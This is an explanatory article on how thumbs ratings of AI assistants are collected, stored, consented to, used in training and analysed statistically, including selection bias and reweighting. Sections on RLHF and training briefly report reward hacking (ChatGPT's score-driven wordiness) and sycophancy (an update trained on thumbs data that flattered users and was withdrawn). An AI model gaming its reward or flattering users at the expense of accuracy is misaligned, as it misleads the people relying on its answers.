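# Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of AI assistants: how they are collected, what they measure and how they are used

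## What a thumbs rating is

A thumbs rating is a user's one-click judgement of an AI assistant's output. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer typed requests, or prompts, and most show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. A thumbs rating is a type of *binary rating*, a term that also covers similar yes-or-no reactions to an assistant's output. It is also *explicit feedback*, which users give on purpose, whereas *implicit feedback* is what a company infers from their behaviour, such as rephrasing a question in the next message.

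Thumbs ratings appeal to developers because they come from the people who use the product. In *BlenderBot 3*, a report on a public chatbot from Meta, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that data from paid workers is hard to scale up and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They also warned that ordinary users may not care enough to give adequate feedback, and that some will sabotage it.

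The practice comes from recommender systems, programs that pick out articles, films or products a person may like. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described one for Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Readers scored each article from 1 to 5, and the software also timed their reading but did not yet use the times in its predictions. In March 2017, Netflix announced that it would replace star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down, after a trial on hundreds of thousands of users (Samuelson, 2017, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*). Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reported a 200% increase in rating activity, meaning that it tripled. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to American adults in August 2022 with both thumbs on every message, before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic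 Interactions* (2023) analyses the data from the BlenderBot 3 launch up to 17 November. OpenAI (2022) gave users' feedback as a reason for releasing ChatGPT and invited them to report bad outputs through the interface.

A thumbs rating on Netflix changes one viewer's suggestions, but a rating of an assistant's answer can be used in training that changes the answers everyone gets. What the rating measures therefore matters much more for an assistant.

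### From click to record

Suppose a tenant gives an assistant her rental agreement and asks for a summary. Seven of the answer's eight sentences are right, but one gives the wrong notice period. She spots the mistake and presses thumbs-down.

What she sees next depends on the product. On BlenderBot 3, a thumbs-down opened a menu of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents ChatGPT's version as of May 2023, in which either thumb opened a text window with a few boxes to tick. A user who asked for a second attempt could mark it as better, worse or the same. This kind of sequence is now a standard design pattern. *Generative AI feedback*, Cloudscape's guidance for designers of web applications, prescribes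 a list of reasons and an optional text field after a thumbs-down.

The tenant may well close the window, or tick "incorrect" and leave. The company's software then stores a record of the thumb, any reason or comment she gave, and usually the surrounding conversation.

The *rated unit* is whatever the rating applies to, which may be part of an answer, one answer or a whole conversation. Here it is one answer of eight sentences. *Location* is information on which part of an answer a rating concerns, and this record has none unless the tenant typed a comment. Without one, an engineer has to check the eight sentences against the agreement to find the bad one. The engineer can do this only if the agreement is in the *item context*, the record of what the user rated and under what conditions, which covers the prompt, earlier turns, source documents, settings and model version. Item context can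 be incomplete. When a commercial customer rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and its settings, but according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive. If the tenant had connected her agreement that way instead of pasting it in, the record would include the faulty summary but not the agreement needed to find the fault.

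### Three uses of one click

Companies use thumbs ratings to monitor product quality, find faults to fix, and train models. The same rating can be useful for one of these purposes and poorly suited to another.

Teams can monitor quality with two figures. The *rating rate* is the share of all answers that receive any rating, and the *up-share* is thumbs-up as a percentage of all ratings given. If users rate 20 answers out of 1,000 and 15 of those ratings are thumbs-up, the rating rate is 2% and the up-share is 75%. The other 980 answers have no rating, which could mean that the user was satisfied or indifferent. This ambiguity is partly by design. Thumbs ratings have no middle option, and *Feedback + Control*, Google PAIR's guide for people who build AI products, defends leaving it out on the ground that "meh" gives a team little to act on.

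Counts are most useful in an *A/B test*, a live trial in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes small A/B tests before a model's launch, which use measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If version B gets a clearly lower share of thumbs-up ratings than version A, the company has a warning even if nobody knows which sentences annoyed users. *Selection bias*, the error that arises when rated answers differ systematically from unrated ones, matters more. If annoyed users rate answers more readily than contented ones, the thumbs-up share will understate how satisfied people are. A comparison of two versions can still be valid if the bias is about the same in both.

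Repair is different, because a single record can be enough. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it particularly wanted reports of harmful outputs and of risks it had not thought of, and it ran a contest for them with prizes of up to $500 in credits. For repair, one rating that exposes a dangerous answer is more useful than thousands of routine approvals, even if the person who sent it was not a typical user. But somebody has to reproduce and trace the fault, so a record without location or item context may be close to useless, even if the rating is honest.

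A company that trains on ratings needs many of them, and it needs them to have *validity*, the degree to which a measure tracks what people take it to measure. Google PAIR's guide recommends thumbs as unambiguous, since nobody can mean yes and no at once. A thumb does show whether someone approves, but it is less clear about what they approve of. In the guide's own example, a viewer gives a video a thumbs-up because she wants more about parenthood, but the recommender records it as a request for more videos by that creator.

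Low validity also does more harm in training than in monitoring. If users give some of their thumbs-up for flattery, a dashboard figure will be a little too high, but training on those ratings can make the flattery more frequent. The result can be *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI added thumbs data to the training of a ChatGPT update in April 2025, reasoning that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic.

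Shuster and colleagues summarise an early experiment comparing bare verdicts with more detailed feedback for training. Paid workers talked to web-searching chatbots and gave several kinds of feedback. Evaluators judged 33.2% of responses from the starting model, BlenderBot 2, to be good. Training on good-or-bad verdicts raised that to 37.8% with the better of two methods. Training on feedback about the component at fault, such as a badly chosen search query, raised it to 42.0%, and using both kinds of feedback raised it to 47.0%. The advantage of component feedback was much smaller with a stronger starting model, SeeKeR, which reached 55.5% with verdicts and 56.7% with component feedback. The workers who named a faulty component also suggested what it should have produced, so the difference cannot be attributed to locating the fault alone.

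### How an assistant learns from judgements

An assistant begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same method, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

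First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking was split into *preference pairs*, which are two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, the model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Learning from scored attempts is called reinforcement learning, and the whole process is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

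No person judged any answer during that last stage, so human opinion reached the assistant only through the reward model's predictions. Those predictions can be wrong in ways that training exploits. *Reward hacking* is raising the score a model is trained on without improving what the score was meant to measure. ChatGPT did this to a mild degree from the start. OpenAI admitted that it was often too wordy, and blamed both the trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough and excessive optimisation against the score. The InstructGPT method already included a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had only imitated examples, but this evidently did not prevent the wordiness.

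In this process, users' thumbs ratings can help train a reward model or serve as a separate score, which the developer weighs against scores for qualities such as correctness and safety. Thumbs don't fit the standard training method well, because it uses pairs of answers and a thumb rates only one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training on rankings as the common practice and methods for single ratings as a less explored alternative. Depending on the application, a company may train its models on the preferences it collects from users or use them only for evaluation. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with further labelled comparisons to train reward models, which made GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to make things up.

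### Annotators and users

Most of what researchers know about learning from human judgement comes from annotators, the people companies pay to judge answers. Those findings don't necessarily apply to users.

OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. It chose them with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Users get no such screening or guidance. Nobody has told the tenant whether an answer with seven correct sentences out of eight deserves a thumbs-up, or whether a correct answer in an irritating tone deserves a thumbs-down. Another user may decide both questions differently.

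Annotators also compare one answer with another. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair need not be correct, only better than the other. A user normally sees one answer and can compare it only with their own expectations. Those expectations differ from person to person and probably rise as assistants improve, so an answer that pleased people in 2022 could disappoint them now.

When several annotators rate the same items, a company can measure how often they agree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, even though they were selected for the work and given the same instructions. Agreement usually can't be measured for thumbs ratings, because a private conversation has only one reader.

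Users do have one advantage in that they know what they wanted. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its contractors had not written most of the prompts and may have misread what the writers meant. But people often ask a question because they do not know the answer. If the tenant had never read her agreement, the wrong notice period would have looked as good as the right one, and she might have given the summary a thumbs-up. An answer can also flatter the user who asked for it. Because of this risk of sycophancy, Lambert lists as an open question, prompted by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whether the author of a prompt should judge the answers.

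Anyone with an account can give a thumbs rating, whereas a company can dismiss a careless annotator. In a benchmark that Shuster and colleagues report, a model trained in the standard way made errors 4% of the time when all contributors were helpful and 31% of the time when half were trolls. The best filter reduced the 31% to 12%. It used each contributor's whole record, so it works only if the company can still tell which ratings came from the same person.

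Anyone relying on a collection of thumbs ratings needs to know three things. The first is who rates, and whether the responses they rate resemble the ones that go unrated. The second is what a thumb means, which could be accuracy, usefulness, tone, agreement with the user's views, or a mix that varies from person to person. The third is what a developer can do with the ratings, given what the record leaves out. These questions are fairly independent. A perfectly representative set of raters could still reward flattery, and an engineer may not be able to tell from a justified thumbs-down which sentence to fix.

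## What assistants record and who presses the buttons

Companies' help pages and privacy notices explain in some detail what happens to a rating after a user gives it, but they contain little about who gives ratings and why. A May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users provides some of this information, though only for early adopters.

### Buttons, menus and comment boxes

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot all have a positive and a negative button for rating an answer, but they differ in what happens after the click. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that by May 2024, ChatGPT had replaced the open text box that followed a thumbs-down with a list of categories. ChatGPT also sometimes showed two answers and asked the user to choose one. Each choice gives OpenAI a preference pair, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer cannot provide.

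Google labels Gemini's buttons "Good response" and "Bad response". According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the user can then pick a reason, write a comment and attach files. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, cannot comment or attach files. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office programs, clicking either thumb opens a pane where Microsoft asks what the user liked or what went wrong.

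MobileAction, a small software vendor, publishes the six reasons a user can choose from when they dislike an answer: the answer was incorrect or incomplete, it missed the request, the assistant was slow or had bugs, the content raised a legal or safety concern, the tone or style was wrong, or something else. Users can pick only one, so they cannot report an answer as both wrong and rude. The first option also combines two faults that need different fixes, correcting a false statement and adding a missing one.

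A menu like this records the type of fault but not its location. MobileAction seems aware of the problem, because it tells users that "the date range was wrong" helps more than "bad answer". Microsoft similarly advises organisations that use its software to report one issue at a time and describe the steps that reproduce it. Users can't follow that advice when they rate a long answer with a thumb, because the answer may have several faults and they have one button for all of them.

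### What goes into the record

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all collect the rated answer and the conversation around it. Anthropic keeps both for up to five years, together with any custom writing style or preferences the user had set. The five-year period took effect with changes to its privacy policy on 8 October 2025. Google keeps staff-reviewed feedback for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat from their history.

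Gemini users can switch off a setting called Keep Activity to stop Google from using their future chats to improve its AI models, but ratings are an exception. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, when someone submits feedback with the setting off, Google also receives the last 24 hours of their chats, along with any uploads and data from connected apps in them.

Microsoft 365 Copilot collects feedback data in stages. Clicking a thumb sends only the rating. If the user then presses Submit, Microsoft also receives the prompt and the response, which may include citations and any changes the Copilot system made to the prompt. Microsoft may separately ask for "content samples", such as the chat history and the files Copilot drew on, and for log files, which it warns may be the only way to find out why Copilot responded as it did. The record of a thumbs-down may therefore contain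 only the rating or nearly everything an engineer needs to investigate the answer.

Microsoft collects the least feedback data from customers in the United States government. It receives no prompts, responses, files or logs with their ratings, whatever settings their administrators choose. By default, their users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down or select a listed issue, but they cannot write a comment. Microsoft can see from these ratings that approval has fallen in some department, but it cannot look up the answers that users disliked.

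The tenant presses the same button in each product, but these rules determine whether a reviewer can check her summary against the rental agreement. If the agreement were in a connected storage service, Anthropic would not receive it. Google collects personal content that Gemini obtained from connected apps, so its reviewers could make the comparison. Microsoft would have the agreement only if she consented to send content samples.

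Companies also differ in whether a rating stays linked to the person who gave it. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Both practices protect privacy, but they make it harder to use a troll filter like the BlenderBot researchers' best one, which needed each contributor's whole record. At Microsoft's workplace customers, however, an administrator can read an employee's feedback with the employee's name on it. An employee who knows this may well hesitate to rate an answer about a pay dispute.

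### A rating as permission to train

Many users have told a company not to train on their conversations, or work for an organisation whose contract rules it out by default, but for some of them, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down changes that. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out of training can still give feedback, and OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation. A copy of the same page dated 13 March 2026 lacks that provision, so the policy's wording differs between versions, though this doesn't show whether the practice did.

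Google has a comparable rule for Gemini Notebook, a research tool that works from documents its users supply. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down sends Google the user's sources, uploads and outputs. Without a rating, Google does not use this material to directly train its foundation models (the large general models that such products run on). Google does not train on content from Google Workspace accounts, which organisations and schools provide, or show it to human reviewers, even if the user rates an answer.

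Microsoft has moved away from training on thumbs ratings, at least for its newest consumer product. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* announced that the models in consumer Copilot would start to learn from user data, and gave aggregated thumbs ratings as an example. Microsoft says it may still train on conversations in the older Copilot app unless the user opts out. But it promises not to train foundation models on prompts, responses or feedback from the app it released on 18 August 2026. It makes the same promise about feedback from business users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, though it may still use that feedback to improve the product in other ways.

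Smaller vendors can be stricter. According to Kerr's *Providing AI Assistant Feedback*, staff at Casefleet, which sells software to lawyers, may read the rated messages and the outputs of any tools the assistant used, but the company does not train models on them.

| Product and account | Training without a rating | Training after a rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal, opted out (OpenAI) | No | Whole conversation may be used |
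| Claude, personal, training not allowed (Anthropic) | No, except for safety models after a safety flag | Whole conversation may be used |
| Claude, business (Anthropic) | No, by default | Whole conversation may be used |
| Gemini, personal, Keep Activity off (Google) | No | Last 24 hours of chats may be used |
| Gemini Notebook, personal (Google) | Not directly for foundation models | Rated content may be used |
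| Gemini Notebook, Workspace (Google) | No | No |
| New Copilot app, personal (Microsoft) | Not for foundation models | Not for foundation models |
| Casefleet (Kerr) | No | No |

Where rating a conversation counts as consent to train on it, that rule probably affects who rates. A person who has opted out of training and knows the rule has a reason not to rate a conversation about an illness or a lawsuit. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can also switch rating off for all their members. In the Playground, a page where developers try out OpenAI's models, the thumbs-down button appears only if an organisation's owner enables it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Confidential work is therefore likely to be underrepresented in the ratings that companies can train on, but none of them has published figures showing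 by how much.

### From monitoring to test sets

In a notice to administrators, Microsoft describes a "Satisfaction rate" that its business customers can use to monitor Copilot. It combines all thumbs ratings of Copilot responses from the previous 28 days, and managers can break it down by organisation or job function. The name is broader than what the rate measures, because the rate leaves out everyone who did not rate a response. A small department may have only a handful of ratings in 28 days.

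Relativity, another maker of legal software, uses ratings to monitor quality, find recurring problems and tune its models. Relativity's *Feedback options (Advanced Access)* tells users to press thumbs-up if the response was "accurate, useful, or aligned with expectations". A response could be accurate but useless to a lawyer, or could match the lawyer's expectations and still be wrong. Relativity does not record which of the three a thumbs-up meant unless the lawyer adds a comment. It also occasionally asks users in a survey how helpful the responses were for completing their task, with five options from "not helpful" to "very helpful". That question is narrower, so the answers should be easier to interpret.

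OpenAI has used flagged answers to test a new model, which avoids several of these difficulties. It had already used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers in training GPT-4. For *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the company took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details, and measured how often the new model made false claims on them. Compared with earlier models, the rate fell by 22.5% when the model could search the web and by 9.6% when it could not. On a separate set of questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, the rate fell by 26.8% with search and 19.7% without.

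Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes questions. In both releases, the gain was smaller on the flagged conversations. OpenAI describes these conversations as especially prone to false claims, which makes them a hard test but a poor guide to how often the model errs in ordinary use.

A rating can carry much less information when it is used to build a test set than when it is used for training, because it only has to identify a prompt worth asking again. Evaluators can then judge the new answer, so it matters little that the user never said which sentence was wrong, or that the old answer came from a retired model. This is useful because default models can be replaced quickly. GPT‑5.3 Instant, for example, was ChatGPT's default for only nine weeks before GPT‑5.5 Instant replaced it.

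Flagged prompts have their own bias, because users can flag only the errors they notice. Comparing models on these prompts may also favor the newer model. If the older model wrote most of the flagged answers, the set consists mostly of prompts on which that model is known to have failed, so a newer model of equal ability would probably look better.

A model's measured improvement depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT‑5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT‑5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. A made-up example shows how this gap can arise. If every response makes eight claims, each with an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Cutting the error rate per claim by 33%,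 to 13.4%, lowers that chance to 1 − 0.866⁸, or about 68%, an 18% reduction. More generally, most long responses can still contain an error after individual claims become much more accurate. Ratings from a user who gives a thumbs-down to every response containing an error would reflect only the smaller improvement.

OpenAI's safety report for a later model, GPT‑5.6, also covers such cases, in a section called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users".

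### What designers recommend

Google PAIR, Amazon's Cloudscape and the business-software company SAP publish guidelines for designers who add rating buttons to a product. All three say that rating should be easy to skip and that users should get an acknowledgement. None cites studies for its advice on thumbs, so the recommendations are best read as professional judgement.

SAP's *AI User Feedback* gives the most specific guidance on placement. Designers can put thumbs beside a single component of a screen or show a pop-up when a whole task is complete, and in either case they should tell users what they are rating. If an assistant displayed the tenant's summary as separate items, each with its own buttons, a thumbs-down beside "notice period" would show where the fault was, even without a comment. However, the extra buttons would clutter the screen, and each item might get fewer ratings.

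Cloudscape recommends asking for reasons only after a thumbs-down and keeping the questions few, warning that too many will make people give up. SAP lets the designer decide whether reasons are optional or mandatory. Requiring a reason gives a fuller record of each complaint submitted, but some users will abandon the form and others will tick any option to get past it.

A company that follows Cloudscape's pattern asks for reasons only after a thumbs-down, so it doesn't learn why people approve of an answer. If some thumbs-up are for flattery, the company has no stated reasons to distinguish them from those for accuracy. Microsoft, Relativity and Casefleet all invite details after either rating, which lets people explain their approval.

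Google PAIR's guide lists five reasons people give feedback: payment, status, personal benefit, altruism and the pleasure of expressing an opinion. Personal benefit is a weaker motive with an assistant than with a recommender because, as Cloudscape says, the feedback benefits product teams and not users directly. That leaves mainly altruism and self-expression, and Google PAIR warns that both can push feedback towards extremes. It also warns that people who think feedback helps only the developer may not give any, or may give bad feedback on purpose.

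The guide recommends telling users what their feedback will change and when. Its examples range from a plain "Thanks for your feedback" to a promise that the next suggested running route will have no hills. An assistant's developer can seldom honestly promise such a specific change, because one rating among millions has no traceable effect on the next model. Cloudscape uses only a thank-you message.

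Google PAIR and SAP also want users to be able to revise their feedback, which matters when users find errors late. The tenant might give her summary a thumbs-up on Monday and discover on Friday that it gives the wrong notice period. In the version of ChatGPT that Cooper and Zafiroglu examined, she could not have changed a rating she had already submitted, and asking the same question again would probably have produced a different answer.

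### Who rated ChatGPT in 2023

Cooper and Zafiroglu wanted to know which users submit feedback, how and why. After a pilot with 32 people at their university, they put a questionnaire online in May 2023. They advertised it on their own social media accounts and on forums for programmers and ChatGPT enthusiasts. They also recruited paid participants through Prolific, a research recruitment website, after a screening survey about chatbot use and feedback.

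Of the 526 people in the final sample, 63.1% were men, more than three quarters were between 18 and 34, and over half lived in Europe outside the United Kingdom. Many were familiar with the technology: 26.5% had formal education or training in AI, machine learning or data science, 21.3% worked or had worked in a related field, and at least 71% used ChatGPT every week.

Most had rated an answer, but far fewer had written a comment.

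| Kind of feedback | Had given it | Of those, gave it about half the times they used ChatGPT, or more |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Better, worse or same, after a second attempt | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Rating rates measured from logs of actual conversations are far lower than these figures. The researchers set out to recruit people who had given feedback, so a high share was inevitable. The last column also concerns occasions of use, so somebody who rates one answer out of thirty in a sitting could truthfully claim to rate every time. People may also overstate how often they rate, and the researchers had no logs to check them against.

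The comparison between kinds of feedback is more informative, because the same people answered about all three. Comments were by far the least common, even in a sample full of enthusiasts. The obvious explanation is that they take more effort, which fits Cloudscape's advice to keep forms short, though the survey did not test forms of different lengths. Difficulty in using the buttons is a less likely explanation, because 95.1% of those who had given feedback found it easy. Among 78 respondents who had used none of the three methods, the most common reason, given by 34.6%, was that they did not know the option existed.

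Daily users of ChatGPT were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, and people with previous experience of AI tools were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Written comments had a somewhat stronger link with region, but the kinds of feedback people gave were otherwise similar across demographic groups. The survey is therefore better evidence that heavy users are over-represented among raters than that men or young people are, though its sample is too unusual to settle either point. Cooper and Zafiroglu call the results exploratory and decline to generalise from them to all ChatGPT users.

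Only the 152 survey respondents who had written comments were asked about their motives, so the survey does not explain why people press a thumb without commenting. The commenters' main reason was to contribute to AI development, followed by describing their own use of the product, reporting technical faults and suggesting new features. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed reasons, although OpenAI had specifically invited reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT.

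Only 11.2% of commenters had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that the company had dealt with their reason for writing. By Google PAIR's reasoning, a lack of follow-up should discourage people from commenting again, but the survey did not follow them over time, so it could not test this.

Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute the shortage of ethical comments largely to the interface. They argue that it encourages quick, frequent, individual judgements about performance and discourages users from discussing answers with one another or giving feedback as a group. They note that OpenAI's feedback channels narrowed as the product grew, from free-form questionnaires to text boxes to single buttons. They want companies to hold a continuing dialogue with the public about what such systems are for, which rating buttons cannot provide.

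The description of the interface is accurate, but the evidence doesn't establish the causal claim. Everyone in the survey had used much the same interface, so there was no comparison group. People who follow AI closely might have written mainly about bugs and features in any text box. A trial that gave a random subset of users a menu with ethical concerns at the top would distinguish between the two explanations, and the company that runs the assistant is best placed to conduct it.

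## Statistical theory: what an average of ratings can show

Company documents and surveys do not show how much more likely annoyed users are than contented users to rate an answer. The share of ratings that are thumbs-up depends heavily on this difference, and simple algebra shows how much.

### From quality to up-share

Call an answer good if its user is satisfied with it, and let q be the share of all answers that are good. Let r₊ be the chance that a satisfied user rates an answer, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Assume for now that satisfied raters always press thumbs-up and dissatisfied raters always press thumbs-down. Then a fraction q·r₊ of all answers gets a thumbs-up and a fraction (1 − q)·r₋ gets a thumbs-down, so:

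up-share = q·r₊ / (q·r₊ + (1 − q)·r₋)

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and 80% of them are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the 8,000 satisfied users leave 80 thumbs-up and the 2,000 dissatisfied users leave 100 thumbs-down. Only 80 of the 180 ratings, or 44%, are thumbs-up, although 80% of the answers are good.

The formula is simpler when written as thumbs-up divided by thumbs-down. This ratio equals the number of good answers per bad answer, q/(1 − q), divided by κ (kappa), which is r₋/r₊. In the example, κ is 5 because dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. A company that knew this could multiply 80/100 by 5 to get four good answers for every bad one, or the true figure of 80%.

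But the company sees only the counts, and other combinations of answer quality and rating habits can produce the same counts. If only half the answers are good, and 1.6% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users rate them, the company again gets 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down.

| κ | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Share of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 29% |
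| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 44% |
| 1.25 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 9.0% | 89% |

Every row gives 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down per 10,000 answers. Any q between 0.8% and 99% gives the same counts if r₊ is 0.008/q and r₋ is 0.01/(1 − q). With three unknowns and only two observed numbers, no calculation on the counts alone can recover q.

More data of the same kind does not help. With ten million answers and the same habits, the margin of error on the up-share would be about 0.2 points, but q could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 99%. The economist Charles Manski studies such identification problems, which persist no matter how large the sample is. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he argues that researchers should report the whole range their data allow instead of making strong assumptions to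 get a single number.

For thumbs ratings, that range is very wide. Its lower end assumes that all 9,820 unrated answers were bad, and its upper end that all were good. For a yes-or-no rating, the width of the range equals the share of unrated answers. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) shows that no narrower range is justified without further assumptions. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran considered such worst-case ranges for surveys in 1953 and abandoned them as too conservative. The ranges are far wider than that for an assistant like Google's Cider Chat, whose programmers rated only about 0.6% of turns, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

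### Comparing two versions

A comparison of two versions can still be valid despite selection bias, and the formula shows when. Suppose version A gives 80% good answers, as before, version B gives 85%, and users have the same rating habits with both. Per 10,000 answers, B gets 85 thumbs-up and 75 thumbs-down, an up-share of 53% compared with A's 44%.

This comparison is valid as long as κ is the same for both versions, because κ then cancels out. From A to B, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down rises by a factor of 1.42, and so does the ratio of good answers to bad ones. If κ is constant, the company can therefore infer the direction of the change and this factor from the ratings, but not how many percentage points the share of good answers gained. Here that share rose by five points, while the share of thumbs-up rose by nearly nine.

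The up-share stays the same if both rating rates change in proportion, for example if a bigger button doubles them. But suppose version C gives only 78% good answers and apologises so well for its mistakes that 4% of dissatisfied users rate instead of 5%. It gets 78 thumbs-up and 88 thumbs-down, an up-share of 47%, so it appears better than A although it is worse.

This can happen even in an A/B test with random assignment. The two groups of users start out alike, but the version they receive can change how readily they rate. In a small test, the difference could also be due to chance. With 10,000 answers each, A and B would have only 180 and 160 ratings, and the margin of error on the difference between their thumbs-up shares would be about 11 points, more than the difference itself.

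### Missing not at random

How serious missing ratings are depends on why they are missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard terms. Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a rating does not depend on anyone's opinion. They are *missing at random* if it depends only on data the company has observed, such as the topic of the prompt. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the unseen opinion itself. This happens whenever satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same kind differ in how often they leave ratings.

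Marlin and colleagues tested this in 2006 on an internet radio service run by Yahoo. Of 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten songs, 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% songs they hated, but only 37% songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then asked them to rate ten songs chosen at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for these songs than for those the same people had chosen to rate. The gap reflects what listeners heard as well as what they chose to rate, because they could steer the station towards music they liked.

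*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that uses ratings of Claude, also warns that thumbs ratings may over-represent both very helpful and very problematic exchanges. Whether this makes the share of thumbs-up ratings too high or too low depends on which kind of exchange users are more likely to rate.

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (2006) analysed 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins. Buyers' feedback was 99% positive, but Dellarocas and Wood estimated that only 79% of buyers were satisfied. In a simpler version of their model, 82% of satisfied buyers left feedback, compared with fewer than 2% of mildly dissatisfied ones. Many traders were thought to keep quiet because they feared a bad rating in retaliation, a fear that users of an AI assistant don't have.

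Dellarocas and Wood could estimate the opinions of silent buyers because sellers could leave feedback too. They proved that feedback from both sides is not enough in general, but is enough if everyone either reports honestly or stays silent. The sales on which only one side commented then show how often each kind of outcome goes unreported. An exchange with an AI assistant has no second party whose ratings could be used this way.

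Raters may also be the happier group in conversations with assistants. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) examined 8,880 customer-service sessions, some with a chatbot and some by phone. Customers had rated only 6% of them. Hong and Potteiger used GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction from every transcript on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.62 for rated sessions and 2.91 for the rest. The size of the gap is uncertain because they could check the model's scores only for rated sessions, and they work for Dimension Labs, which sells this kind of analysis. But a company shouldn't assume that unhappy users are more likely to rate and that its up-share therefore understates satisfaction.

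### Reweighting the ratings

*Inverse-probability weighting*, which comes from survey sampling, weights each response by the number of people it represents. If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users rate, each thumbs-up stands for 100 answers and each thumbs-down for 20. In the running example, the 80 thumbs-up then give 80 × 100 = 8,000 good answers and the 100 thumbs-down give 100 × 20 = 2,000 bad ones, which are the true counts.

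*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to recommender systems. In one test, the researchers showed only 5% of a set of film ratings, with high ratings more likely to be visible, and used these to estimate how accurately different programs predicted the whole set. A plain average put one program's error at 0.01 stars and another's at 0.17. The true errors were 0.10 and 0.03, so the plain average made the worse program look better. The weighted average was almost exactly right for both.

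In that test the researchers knew the chance that each rating would be visible because they had set it themselves. When that chance depends on the user's opinion, their method needs a small random sample to estimate the weights. On the Yahoo data, they used about 2,700 of the ratings of randomly chosen songs to correct a program trained on more than 300,000 voluntary ratings. The program's mean squared error on the remaining ratings of random songs was 0.99, compared with 1.89 without the correction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also corrects for selection when training reward models on clicks, copies and skips.

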